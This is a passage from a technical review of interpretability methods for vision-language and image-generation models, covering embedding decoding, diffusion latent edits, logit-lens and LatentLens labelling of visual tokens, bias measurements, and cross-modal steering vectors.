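unCLIP made it possible to look at cases where CLIP's labels are wrong. CLIP gave an apple with the word "iPod" written over it a 99.98% probability of being an iPod and 0.02% of being a Granny Smith. From the same embedding, unCLIP usually generated apples and never an iPod. The embedding had therefore kept the apple, although the written word decided which label scored highest.

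Ramesh and colleagues also blended two photographs by rotating one embedding towards the other, which mixed their content and style. In another experiment, they kept only some of an embedding's principal components. With 20 components, the pictures showed roughly what kinds of object were in the scene, such as food and perhaps a container, while with up to 320 they showed tomatoes and a bottle. The generator had to fill the whole frame in both cases, so most of the detail in a picture decoded from 20 numbers must come from the generator's training.

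In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) optimised the pixels of images to match a text embedding. During the 3,400 optimisation steps, they raised the resolution from 64 to 224 pixels and randomly shifted, rotated and recoloured the image. This produced recognisable pictures even for unusual prompts, such as a panda mixing chemicals.

Other researchers looked for directions inside the generator. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, altered the narrow middle layer of a diffusion model, whose outputs $h_t$ they called h-space. At each step, the model combines an estimate $P_t$ of the finished image with a term $D_t$ that points back towards the noise. In the notation of *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), which still builds on this method, an edited step is

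$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t(\tilde h_t)+D_t(h_t)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ rises towards 1 as the image becomes clean, and $\tilde h_t$ is the altered vector. The method applies the alteration only to $P_t$ because the two terms depend on the model's noise estimate with opposite signs, so altering both would cancel almost the whole edit. For example, if $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.50 to 0.51 in one step, raising the noise estimate by 1 in both terms would change the left-hand term by −0.714 and the right-hand term by +0.700.

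Kwon and colleagues report that the same shift has a similar effect on different images, and that a larger shift has a stronger effect. They tested this on image collections with narrow subjects, such as faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses such a shift to add a smile, but notes that h-space doesn't fully determine the image. Some information bypasses the middle layer, as *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out, so a failed edit there doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept.

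*Concept Sliders* (2023) changes the generator's weights instead of a vector. For each concept, training finds two small matrices $A$ and $B$ that make one attribute more likely and its opposite less likely:

$$W=W_0+\alpha BA$$

The user then sets $\alpha$ to adjust the strength of the edit. In the version that *CASL* (2026) used as a baseline, the product has rank 4, so a 768 × 768 weight matrix needs 6,144 new numbers instead of 589,824. Training creates the slider, so its success shows that a small change to the weights can control a property, but not that the original model already had a direction for it.

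### Interpolating text embeddings, 2025 and 2026

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, get similar control without any training. They leave the image generator alone and alter the text vectors that it receives, one per token:

$$E(p)'=E(p)+\alpha\,d_s$$

To find the direction $d_s$ for age, the method has a language model write pairs of prompts such as "a shot of a young person" and "a shot of an old person". It then averages the vectors for "young" and for "old", subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. A language model also chooses which tokens of the user's prompt to alter, such as "man" for a smile in a picture of "a man".

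A search then sets the range of $\alpha$. It generates pictures at several strengths and uses DreamSim, a model of human similarity judgements, to measure how different neighbouring pictures look. It adjusts the strengths until these differences are about equal, and discards pictures too close to the original or too far from it. The search needs about 14 images and 26 seconds per prompt.

The choice of tokens strongly affects the result. Altering only the first token raised the score for the requested property by 0.15, compared with 0.38 for the chosen tokens and 0.44 for all tokens. But altering all tokens also moved the picture further from the original, with a DreamSim distance of 0.34 compared with 0.20 for the chosen tokens.

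The next table compares the method with five others. Unevenness measures how poorly changes in the property match changes in the picture's overall look, and lower is better.

| Method | What it changes | Image generator | Gain in property | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FluxSpace | Generator's internal activations | Flux.dev | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| SAEdit | Text vectors, through a trained SAE | Flux.dev | 0.18 | 0.36 |
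| Concept Sliders for Flux | Generator's weights | Flux.dev | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman | Text vectors | Flux.dev | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | Added trained module | Flux-Kontext | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman | Text vectors | Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SliderEdit | Added trained modules | Flux-Kontext | 0.75 | 0.50 |

On the same generator, simple addition does about as well as trained sliders. The last three rows involve two different generators, so they can't show which method is better. FluxSpace's unevenness is low partly because it makes only small changes.

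Flux.dev gets its per-token vectors from T5, a language model trained only on text. A direction from T5 can still control a visual property because the generator has learned what to draw for T5's vectors. The result is evidence about that learned link, not about a space that text and images share.

*Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending* (2026) matches the tokens of two prompts, then moves gradually from one whole prompt to the other. To edit an existing image, it captions the image, then moves from that caption to the target prompt.

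Decoding CLIP's own embeddings remains useful for diagnosis. *un²CLIP* (2025) decodes the embeddings of images that CLIP gets wrong, to suggest which visual details the embeddings have lost. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) decodes embeddings after changing their SAE features. Changing ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisy pictures, and the published examples include outright failures.

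### Links between words and visual properties

A decoded picture has to include details that the prompt doesn't specify. For example, a picture of "a nurse" usually shows a person with an apparent gender, though the word doesn't indicate one. Kazemi and colleagues inverted CLIP 100 times for each of several prompts and used a different CLIP model to classify the people in the pictures as men or women.

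| Prompt (shortened) | Classified as women, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nurse | 100 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 100 |
| Midwife | 100 |
| Person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| Mechanic | 3 |
| Successful student | 2 |
| Firefighter | 1 |
| Construction worker | 1 |

The classifier might have judged gender by the uniform or the setting. However, it classified all 100 pictures for "a male nurse" as men, so it wasn't simply equating nurses with women.

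The counts show the direction of an association better than its strength. Optimisation looks for the best match, so if images of women matched "nurse" with a similarity of 0.31 and images of men with 0.30, all 100 runs could end with a woman. Kazemi and colleagues also warn that behaviour found by inversion may not appear in CLIP's ordinary uses.

They also found sexual associations. For each of five female celebrities' names, a safety filter flagged between 9 and 94 of 100 pictures, compared with 7 to 22 for each of four male celebrities' names. The filter relies on CLIP embeddings, so pictures optimised against CLIP may trigger it more easily than ordinary pictures.

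An unwanted link between attributes can also come from the researcher's own examples. Ekin and Gandelsman show an age edit that also changes apparent gender because the prompts contrasted young women with old men. Balancing the prompts and averaging only over the words for age gave a cleaner edit.

If a profession edit changes apparent gender, a researcher can test whether the text direction is responsible. Let $d$ be the direction for the profession and $w$ the direction from "man" to "woman", scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of $d$ that lies along $w$ gives

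$$d'=d-(d\cdot w)\,w$$

If $d'$ still changes apparent gender, the link lies in the generator or in directions that $w$ doesn't capture.

Complete editing systems show the same problem on a larger scale. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested editors with written instructions rather than altered vectors. Given 50 occupation prompts, two editors shifted apparent gender towards the stereotype at rates of 84% and 86%. A separate test covered 5,040 portraits edited by three systems. None of the prompts mentioned skin tone, but 62 to 71% of the outputs had lighter skin. The share was 72 to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people. These tests can't show which component causes these shifts.

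Describing a role in the prompt instead of just naming the job can also change the gender depicted. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), this happened for 15 of 67 occupations, 13 times from male to female. A result for one phrasing may therefore not hold for the profession in general.

### Detail that the generator adds

A trained generator produces a clean, complete picture even from a vector that contains very little information. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives an example from sharpening satellite-style images. If an intact building and a damaged one look the same at low resolution, a decoder cannot determine from that input which one was there and can only draw the more plausible one. The same problem arises when an embedding has lost that distinction.

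A decoder can also produce pictures from vectors unlike any real image embedding. Ramesh and colleagues passed text embeddings to unCLIP as if they were image embeddings and got reasonable results, although the decoder also received the caption in the examples they show. Image quality fell. The FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, was 16.55, compared with 7.99 when another model first converted the text embeddings into image embeddings. Because FID is calculated over a set of images, it can't show whether a single picture came from an unrealistic embedding.

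The best measurements of this problem come from studies that try to reconstruct what people saw from their brain scans, often by translating brain activity into CLIP embeddings and then decoding them. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) shuffled the brain data so that they held no information about individual images. The researchers still got convincing results by generating five pictures and keeping the one most like the target. When they gave the generator the true embeddings of the target images, the output had similar content but often looked quite different, so even perfect embeddings would not have recovered the originals.

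*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compressed about 14,000 brain measurements into 50 numbers. One method's reconstructions from those 50 numbers kept 75% of their DreamSim score, 89% of their pixel correlation and 95% of their CLIP similarity, so much of the apparent quality came from the generator. The paper recommends reporting two reference scores, one with random input and one with the true embeddings. The same reference scores would suit images generated from edited embeddings.

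According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), the output approaches a typical picture of the category as the input's influence weakens. A realistic picture is therefore weak evidence that the vector held the details. Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026) met this problem in *Do You Remember?* when they decoded a language model's hidden states for images of faces. They got blurred facial outlines, which they later suspected came from the decoder. In a controlled test, the decoder produced clear faces from the image codes before the language model but only noise from the hidden states after it. They conclude that the hidden states contain almost no recoverable visual information. That is too strong, because another decoder might succeed, and the language model had been fine-tuned on only 1,000 images of one narrow kind.

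Generators can also leave things out. Ekin and Gandelsman's generator drew five fingers even when the prompt specified six, so a property missing from the picture may still be in the vector.

### Checks on a decoded picture

Generating ten or more pictures from the same vector, each with different starting noise, helps separate what the vector determines from what the generator adds. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) did this with pixel optimisation. The pictures kept their content but were sometimes mirrored, so the vector had not fixed left and right. A property shared by all the pictures may still come from the generator, which might put grass under every dog. Pictures generated from the average image embedding show what the generator tends to produce whatever the vector. Shirakawa's experiment is a good reason to publish all the samples,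 or a random selection, instead of the best.

Re-encoding the picture shows whether it has the target embedding. In the toy space, the target for the edit with $\alpha=3$ was (0.24, 0.94, 0.22), but no photograph there can have a cosine similarity above 0.91 with that vector. If the similarity falls clearly short in a real model, the generator has produced something more ordinary than the target. This check is circular for pixel optimisation, where even meaningless noise passes, so a different encoder should be used. A common variant compares the change in the image embedding with the change in the text embedding. *Preserve or Modify?* (2024) found that this score often depends on parts of the image unrelated to the edit, so a specific property such as apparent gender needs its own classifier or human judges.

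The edit should also be compared with random directions that rotate the embedding by the same angle. Differences between the embeddings of unrelated captions make a stricter comparison than noise, which may have little effect on the generated image. If a profession edit changes apparent gender in 35 of 100 portraits and unrelated edits change it in 30, the profession explains little of the change.

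Decoding the same embedding with a second method helps to identify biases in the first generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that changing the diffusion model changed the pictures meant to explain a feature. Two generators trained on similar web images may share biases, so pixel optimisation provides a more independent comparison. unCLIP often swaps the colours of two objects when it reconstructs an image, and the fault could lie in either CLIP or the generator. Kazemi and colleagues inverted "a big dog chasing a small kitten" without a trained generator and got a big kitten chasing a small dog. The two methods make different assumptions about images, so the tendency to attach attributes to the wrong objects probably originates in CLIP.

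## Naming what visual tokens hold inside a language model

Researchers also try to label each visual token in a vision-language model with words that describe its patch of the image, because a word, unlike a generated picture, doesn't have to fill in details that the vector lacks. The methods for doing this are called lenses, and most need no training because the language model already has vectors for words.

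### Three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues describe a form that the common lenses share. It starts with a hidden state $h$ and a set of reference vectors $r_1, r_2, \dots$, each with a text label. The lens then takes three steps:

1. Score the hidden state against every reference vector, $s_j=f(h,r_j)$.
2. Keep the $k$ reference vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return their labels.

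The lenses differ mainly in their reference vectors. EmbeddingLens uses the input word embeddings, the fixed vectors that the language model looks up for vocabulary tokens before its first layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, uses the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The model multiplies this matrix by the last hidden state to score each possible next token. LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues' own method, uses the hidden states of caption words, stored after running the captions through the language model. The logit lens compares vectors by dot product, and the other two use cosine similarity.

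In the paper's main example, a patch shows part of a building with many storeys. LatentLens matched it to the word "stories" in a caption containing "building with many stories". A toy example shows why the lenses can disagree about such a patch. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for floors of a building and the second for tales, and the patch's vector is (1, 0). If every reference vector has length 1, each one's score against the patch is its first number. The scores below are invented.

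| Lens | Reference vectors | Scores for the building patch |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | One input vector per vocabulary token | "roof" 0.80, "stories" 0.71 |
| Logit lens | One output vector per vocabulary token | "high" 0.90, "stories" 0.20 |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of words in captions, from several layers | "stories" in "building with many stories" 0.95, "stories" in "bedtime stories" 0.31 |

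The input vector for "stories" covers both floors and tales, so it matches the patch only moderately well. In the caption, the earlier words make the meaning clear. The logit lens tends to return words that could come next, such as "high" after "ten stories". This also happens in real models. For an image containing written text, LatentLens labelled one visual token "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which could each follow "couch".

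### What LatentLens found

Krojer and colleagues connected each of three language models (OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B) to each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector in these nine models, using detailed captions. They also tested six off-the-shelf vision-language models. Their reference vectors came from 2.99 million short captions in Visual Genome, a dataset of image region descriptions. For each vocabulary token, they stored up to 20 hidden states at each of eight layers.

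GPT-5 judged the labels for 100 patches per model at each layer. Each prompt contained the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the top five words from one lens. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fitted. In 1,020 cases that the researchers also judged, GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

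On average, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. In the nine trained models, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% from the first layer to the last. The logit lens was below 25% in early layers but reached 60 to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. EmbeddingLens reached 34 to 62% with OLMo but less than 20% with Qwen2.

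The logit lens might do badly in early layers only because their hidden states have a different format from the last layer's. A variant called Tuned Lens addresses this by learning a correction for each layer. Krojer and colleagues tried it on four of their models. It raised the average in one, from 7.1% to 8.9%, and lowered it in the other three.

With LatentLens, interpretability averaged only 33 to 35% in some larger off-the-shelf models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026, the team traced these low scores to hubs, a few reference vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens whatever the image showed. They removed the hubs by rescaling each dimension to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, separately for visual tokens and text. Interpretability then stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across all layers, so the original low scores came largely from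 the lens rather than the models.

### Why early visual tokens match middle-layer text

When visual tokens enter the language model, their nearest text neighbours come mostly from its middle layers, rather than its first layers as would be expected. With OLMo and SigLIP, for example, most neighbours of the visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six off-the-shelf models.

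Their explanation is that a word enters the language model without context and picks it up over several layers. An image patch has already picked up context in the image encoder, where patches exchange information, so it enters the language model in a state like that of a word several layers in.

They support this by comparing each token with its own input vector. For text tokens, the cosine similarity often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers. However, the visual tokens' vectors were longer than those of text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100, and each layer adds its result to the existing vector. If a vector has length 1, adding another of length 1 at right angles gives a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original. If the original has length 10, the similarity is 0.995. The visual tokens may therefore keep their direction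 partly because their vectors are long, whether or not they already contain context.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. They found that the lengths of informative visual tokens match those of middle-layer hidden states. They also report that feeding visual tokens directly into the middle layers is sufficient, and that the earliest layers can worsen performance.

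Hubs could exaggerate the leap in some models. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, visual tokens from every layer were closest to text from layer 16. A few hubs among the text vectors stored at layer 16 would produce the same result. Repeating the layer comparison after rescaling would test this.

### An image encoder that never trained on text

DINOv2's visual tokens were about as interpretable as those of CLIP and SigLIP, even though DINOv2 learned from images alone. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions, so their patch vectors might already resemble language before they reach the projector. With LLaMA3, an average of 77% of visual tokens were interpretable for DINOv2 and 62% for SigLIP.

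An image encoder therefore doesn't need language training to produce readable visual tokens. A series of tests with OLMo and CLIP suggests that the link to words can come from training the projector. The last column gives the average number of top-five labels that each version shared with the original model.

| Change in training | Interpretable visual tokens | Shared labels, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
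| None (original model) | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Projector reduced to one linear layer | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Answering "top" or "bottom" instead of captioning | 38.1% | 0.0 |

When the projector was trained only to help the model identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, the original labels disappeared. Training on captions evidently teaches the projector to place patches near suitable words. But the projector can only pass on distinctions that the encoder makes, so DINOv2 must already distinguish, say, towers from trees. This fits the finding that separately trained image and text models group many of the same things together. The linear projector is further evidence that the two spaces are easy to connect, but the team tested it only with CLIP.

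Readable visual tokens don't guarantee good captions. On a 10-point scale, captions from the three DINOv2 models scored 4.3 to 4.5, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the models with CLIP or SigLIP.

### What changes in the earlier account

Before LatentLens, results from the logit lens suggested that visual tokens become readable only late in the language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA 1.5 on 170 photographs with large objects. In the best layer for each photograph, on average layer 25.7 out of 33, the correct class name was the top label for an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the average share was 6.5%, again in a late layer.

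Neo and colleagues concluded that the language model gradually refines visual tokens towards words. They also accepted the view from earlier work that the projector's output has no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. The LatentLens results contradict that view, including for a LLaVA 1.5 model. The results also suggest that the late peak arises instead because the logit lens compares every layer with vectors meant for the last one.

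Gradual refinement may still occur in some models. In Krojer and colleagues' nine models, the language model was never trained on images, and the visual tokens changed little as they passed through its layers. In the off-the-shelf Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model was trained on images, the visual tokens' similarity to their input vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10. So visual tokens can change a great deal even if they are readable from the start.

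The 23.7% and 68% figures are not directly comparable because Neo and colleagues required the exact class name as the top label, while GPT-5 accepted any fitting word among five. Lenses can be compared fairly only under the same judge.

The other main result from Neo and colleagues doesn't depend on a lens. They replaced selected visual tokens with an average token and counted how many correct answers to questions like "What is on the bed?" became wrong.

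| Tokens replaced in LLaVA 1.5 | Average number | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| The object's patches and their immediate neighbours | 33 | 87% |
| Those with the most influence according to a gradient method | 40 | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 0% |

The information needed to name an object is therefore concentrated in and around its patches, which makes it reasonable to look for the name there.

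### Reading images through text-recognition heads

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) built a lens from the model's attention heads that read written words. Attention heads copy information from one token to another. The team placed random English words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and measured how strongly each head's output favoured the written word. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages destroyed the model's ability to read the words. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

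These heads also work on patches without text. When the team forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". To avoid running the model again for every patch, they combined the heads into one matrix. A head's value matrix $W_V$ selects what to copy, and its output matrix $W_O$ writes the result into the receiving token. The sum over the selected heads is

$$L=\sum_{\text{heads}}W_O W_V$$

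Multiplying a hidden state $h$ by $L$ gives roughly what all these heads would output if they attended only to that token. The team then applies the ordinary logit lens to $Lh$ and calls the combination the verbalization lens.

The lens gives readable labels from the input layer onwards, such as "cloud" for a patch of cloud. On COCO photographs, it detected almost perfectly at every layer whether an image contained a given object. Using all attention heads instead of the selected ones worked less well. The lens was only slightly better than the alternatives at locating objects. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.190, compared with 0.161 for the logit lens and 0.167 for the same number of random heads.

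With GPT-5 as the judge, the verbalization lens did about as well as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 points better on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Feucht and colleagues published this result before the LatentLens team reported how hubs affect that model, so much of the advantage may disappear after rescaling.

They also used the lens in reverse to edit what the model sees. An approximate inverse of $L$ converts the output vector of a word into a direction $v$ among the visual tokens. To replace an old concept with a new one, they change each visual token $a$ to

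$$a'=a-\lambda v_{\text{old}}+\alpha\lambda v_{\text{new}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{a\cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}$$

If a token contains nothing of the old concept, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the token hardly changes. After an edit from "ant" to "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod with the ant's reddish-brown colour resting on a green stem. After an edit from "tractor" to "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to look like a classic car, because the wheels and the driver were still there. On 256 ImageNet photographs, these edits were more effective than the same edits with plain output vectors.

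The edits had to be strong to work, with the new concept added at about four times the strength of the old one in the published examples. Like other steering results, they don't show that the model normally relies on these directions.

### Labels that come from the captions

LatentLens can only return words that occur in its captions. Visual Genome mostly describes objects in everyday scenes, so a medical scan would still get everyday labels. Nouns make up 45 to 50% of all labels, and Krojer and colleagues warn that this may reflect the captions more than the visual tokens.

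In tests on three models, using only 1% of the stored vectors lowered the share of interpretable tokens from 72% to 67%, and using 0.1% lowered it to 58%. So the overall result doesn't depend on having millions of captions, but random samples of the same captions can't reveal a bias they all share.

In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the best-matching captions for 20 visual tokens over several rounds, keeping the versions with the highest similarity. It found a closer match for 17 tokens, and the top word changed for 7. The exact top label depends partly on which captions are available, so repeating the analysis with captions from a different source is a useful check on which labels remain. The verbalization lens provides another comparison because it draws on the model's whole vocabulary.

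### Labels that fit too easily

GPT-5 could accept a word that named something visible in the box, expressed a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the image. The word "tree" could therefore make a patch of sky count as interpretable if there was a tree in another corner. Across ten of the models, 65% of the accepted words named something in the box, 19% were related ideas such as "background", and 16% named something elsewhere.

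Agreement with human judges doesn't solve this problem, because they used the same three categories. A better baseline is a model whose visual tokens should have no meaningful labels. After only 100 steps of projector training, about 12% of tokens counted as interpretable. More worryingly, 38% of the top-or-bottom model's tokens passed even though it shared no labels with the captioning model, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A researcher could also give the judge each patch with labels from another image, to measure how often labels fit by chance.

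*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses annotated images to test whether a lens finds the right word for an object, colour, shape or relation, which removes the need for a lenient judge. The paper's own lens runs one hidden state through the remaining layers while blocking attention to all other tokens, then reads the model's output. That output can therefore depend on the rest of the image only through what the hidden state already contains.

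On Qwen3-VL-8B, the right word was among the top ten in 54.7% of cases, averaged over five tasks and all layers. The figure was 25.1% for Patchscopes, an older method that inserts the hidden state into a different prompt. The comparison didn't include LatentLens. The test is also lenient in one way, because only one of an object's visual tokens has to produce the right word, so an object that covers 50 patches gets 50 chances.

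### Labels for tokens without image content

A nearest-neighbour search always returns some reference vector, even if the visual token contains nothing about the image. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of visual tokens at the input carry no image-specific meaning. Some of these have almost the same vector in every image, but EmbeddingLens still returned the nearest vocabulary items, "igh" for one group and "jav" for another. Removing both groups from LLaVA 1.5 changed its average score across several benchmarks from 52.7 to 52.8.

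"Igh" is obviously not a description, but a meaningless visual token could just as easily lie closest to a plausible word like "sky". Running the lens on many unrelated images and counting how often each label appears can catch this. If "sky" is the top label for the same position in photographs of kitchens and offices, it carries no information about the photograph. The same test would reveal the hubs in LatentLens.

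A visual token can still hold information about the image when its label is unreadable. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens labelled image patches in late layers with commas, articles and prepositions. After the paper removed a component common to text representations, the same patches got labels such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

### Labels that have no effect on the answer

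*Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that visual tokens usually come before the question, so their labels depend only on the image. The building patch has the same label whether the question is about the number of floors or the colour of the sky. A lens therefore shows what is available to the model, not what the model uses for a particular answer.

Neo and colleagues found a possible example in a photograph of apples, where some background tokens had numbers as labels, as if they held a count. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared under the logit lens afterwards. The researchers suspect that the language model produces the numbers as a side effect.

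Krojer and colleagues say they don't know whether the LatentLens labels influence what the model does. They tried setting either interpretable or uninterpretable tokens to zero and comparing the captions, but considered the results too preliminary to publish. A fair comparison would replace equal numbers of both kinds, matched for position, because tokens in the middle of an object may be more interpretable and more important.

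Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, instead trained models to have readable visual tokens. For an object word $v$, let $P$ be all the visual tokens and $P'$ those inside the object's bounding box. Their extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}=-\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s\in P'}\log p(v\mid h_s)-\frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{s\notin P'}\log\big(1-p(v\mid h_s)\big)$$

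where $p(v\mid h_s)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to the word at token $s$ in the last layer. For a photograph of a cat, the loss falls as "cat" becomes more probable inside the box and less probable outside it.

| Test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the lens loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the lens map with the described object | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present | 90.5% | 93.9% |
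| General questions about images (VQAv2) | 80.6% | 80.9% |

The loss directly trains the model to produce better maps, so the improvement in the maps is weak evidence that the model relies on these labels. The gain on yes-or-no questions is more informative because the model has to answer in text. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also found a smaller gain (87.9% compared with 86.3%) when they trained the model on a different task. But the lens loss also gives the model information about which patches contain the object, which may account for some of the improvement. A control with the boxes shuffled between images would help to separate this effect from that of the labels.

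## Steering one modality with a direction found in the other

In steering, researchers compute a concept direction from one modality, add it as a steering vector to the hidden states of the other, and check whether the output changes. This is a stronger test than a lens, which can label a visual token "happy" even if the label has no effect on the model's answer.

### From minimal pairs to a steered output

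Zeng and colleagues ran this test in both directions on UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. Unlike diffusion models, which only produce images, these models use the same weights for text and image codes, so the same vector can go into either kind of output. The procedure has six steps:

1. Build 100 minimal pairs for each concept, which differ in that concept and as little else as possible. A text pair is "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For an image pair, an image model generates a picture, and an editing model makes one happy and one sad version of it.
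2. Run every input through the model and keep one vector per layer. For a sentence this is the hidden state of the last word, and for a picture it is the average over all image tokens.
3. At each layer $\ell$, average the differences between partners and scale the result to length 1:

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell}-h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right),\qquad \hat v_\ell=\frac{v_\ell}{\|v_\ell\|}$$

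4. Add this vector to the hidden states while the model generates. The sign of $\alpha$ sets the direction (happy or sad) and its size sets the strength:

$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha\,\hat v_\ell$$

5. Repeat with different strengths, up to the point where the output breaks down.
6. Compare each steered output with the unsteered output for the same prompt, and judge separately how strongly it shows the concept and how good it is.

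The eight concepts were emotion, age, cleanness, chaos, size, depth (near or far), position (left or right) and colour (red or blue). Each concept had 20 neutral prompts, such as a photograph of a traffic cone in an empty car park. For text output, the models had to describe a day in the city and mention the same subject.

The team steered four neighbouring layers at a time, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model. In Emu3.5, which is about twice as deep, they steered eight at a time. They added the vector to every generated token and, when steering text, also to the words in the prompt that name the subject. They added each transferred vector to the same layers it came from.

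The usable steering strength $\alpha$ varied widely. In UniAR, it went up to 100 for text, 15 for images steered with a text vector and 10 for images steered with an image vector. In Liquid, the corresponding limits were 25, 1.5 and 0.5.

One weakness of the text pairs is that all 100 happy sentences end in the same word, so the average difference includes every difference between the words "happy" and "sad", even those unrelated to emotion. In text output, the vector might succeed just by making the model repeat the word, but that can't explain a smile in a picture.

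### Measuring recovery

Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was given the steered and unsteered outputs in random order and chose, for example, the happier one. An answer counted as correct if it matched the direction of steering, and a tie counted as wrong. The concept rate is the share of correct answers over the 20 prompts. The area under the curve (AUC) of concept rate against steering strength is roughly the average concept rate over all strengths, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

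Recovery compares a transferred vector with a native one, which comes from the same modality that it steers:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{AUC of the transferred vector}}{\text{AUC of the native vector}}$$

In this invented example, both vectors steer pictures towards happiness:

| Vector | Weak push | Medium push | Strong push | Average concept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From pictures (native) | 40% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
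| From sentences (transferred) | 30% | 60% | 78% | 56% |

Recovery is 0.56/0.70, or 0.80. A recovery of 1 means that the transferred vector steers as well as the native one when each is applied over its own usable range of strengths, though the two may have different effects at the same strength. In Liquid, for instance, the usable range for steering pictures was three times as wide for text vectors as for image vectors.

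The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, which is respectable but leaves some noise. A judge who always guessed and never answered "tie" would produce a concept rate of 0.5. This judge evidently guessed less than that, because most left-right vectors scored below 0.2. The scores for chaos are more doubtful, because a vector that merely damaged pictures could make them look more chaotic when applied in either direction, and would then score 0.5 without representing chaos.

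The concept rate also does not measure quality. For text, it peaked at about 40% of the maximum strength, where fluency had fallen to about three quarters of its normal level. Fluency collapsed at higher strengths. Pictures degraded less. At 60% of the maximum strength, their coherence was still about 90% of normal, and the concept rate had almost reached its peak.

### Which concepts transfer

The table shows recovery averaged over the three models and three layer ranges, leaving out cases where the native vector's AUC was below 0.2.

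| Concept | Text vector steering images | Image vector steering text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Steering therefore transfers in both directions for most concepts, but text vectors transfer better. The averages for emotion are identical, but the individual results vary a lot. When image vectors steered text, emotion ranged from 0.48 in Liquid's early layers to 1.59 in Emu3.5's late layers.

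The best layers for steering also depended on which modality the vector came from. Text vectors steered images best in the middle layers of all three models, with average recoveries of 0.84 in UniAR, 1.23 in Emu3.5 and 1.29 in Liquid. Image vectors steered text best in UniAR's early layers (0.96) and in the late layers of Emu3.5 (0.87) and Liquid (0.91). In Liquid's middle layers, image vectors steered text with an average recovery of only 0.39.

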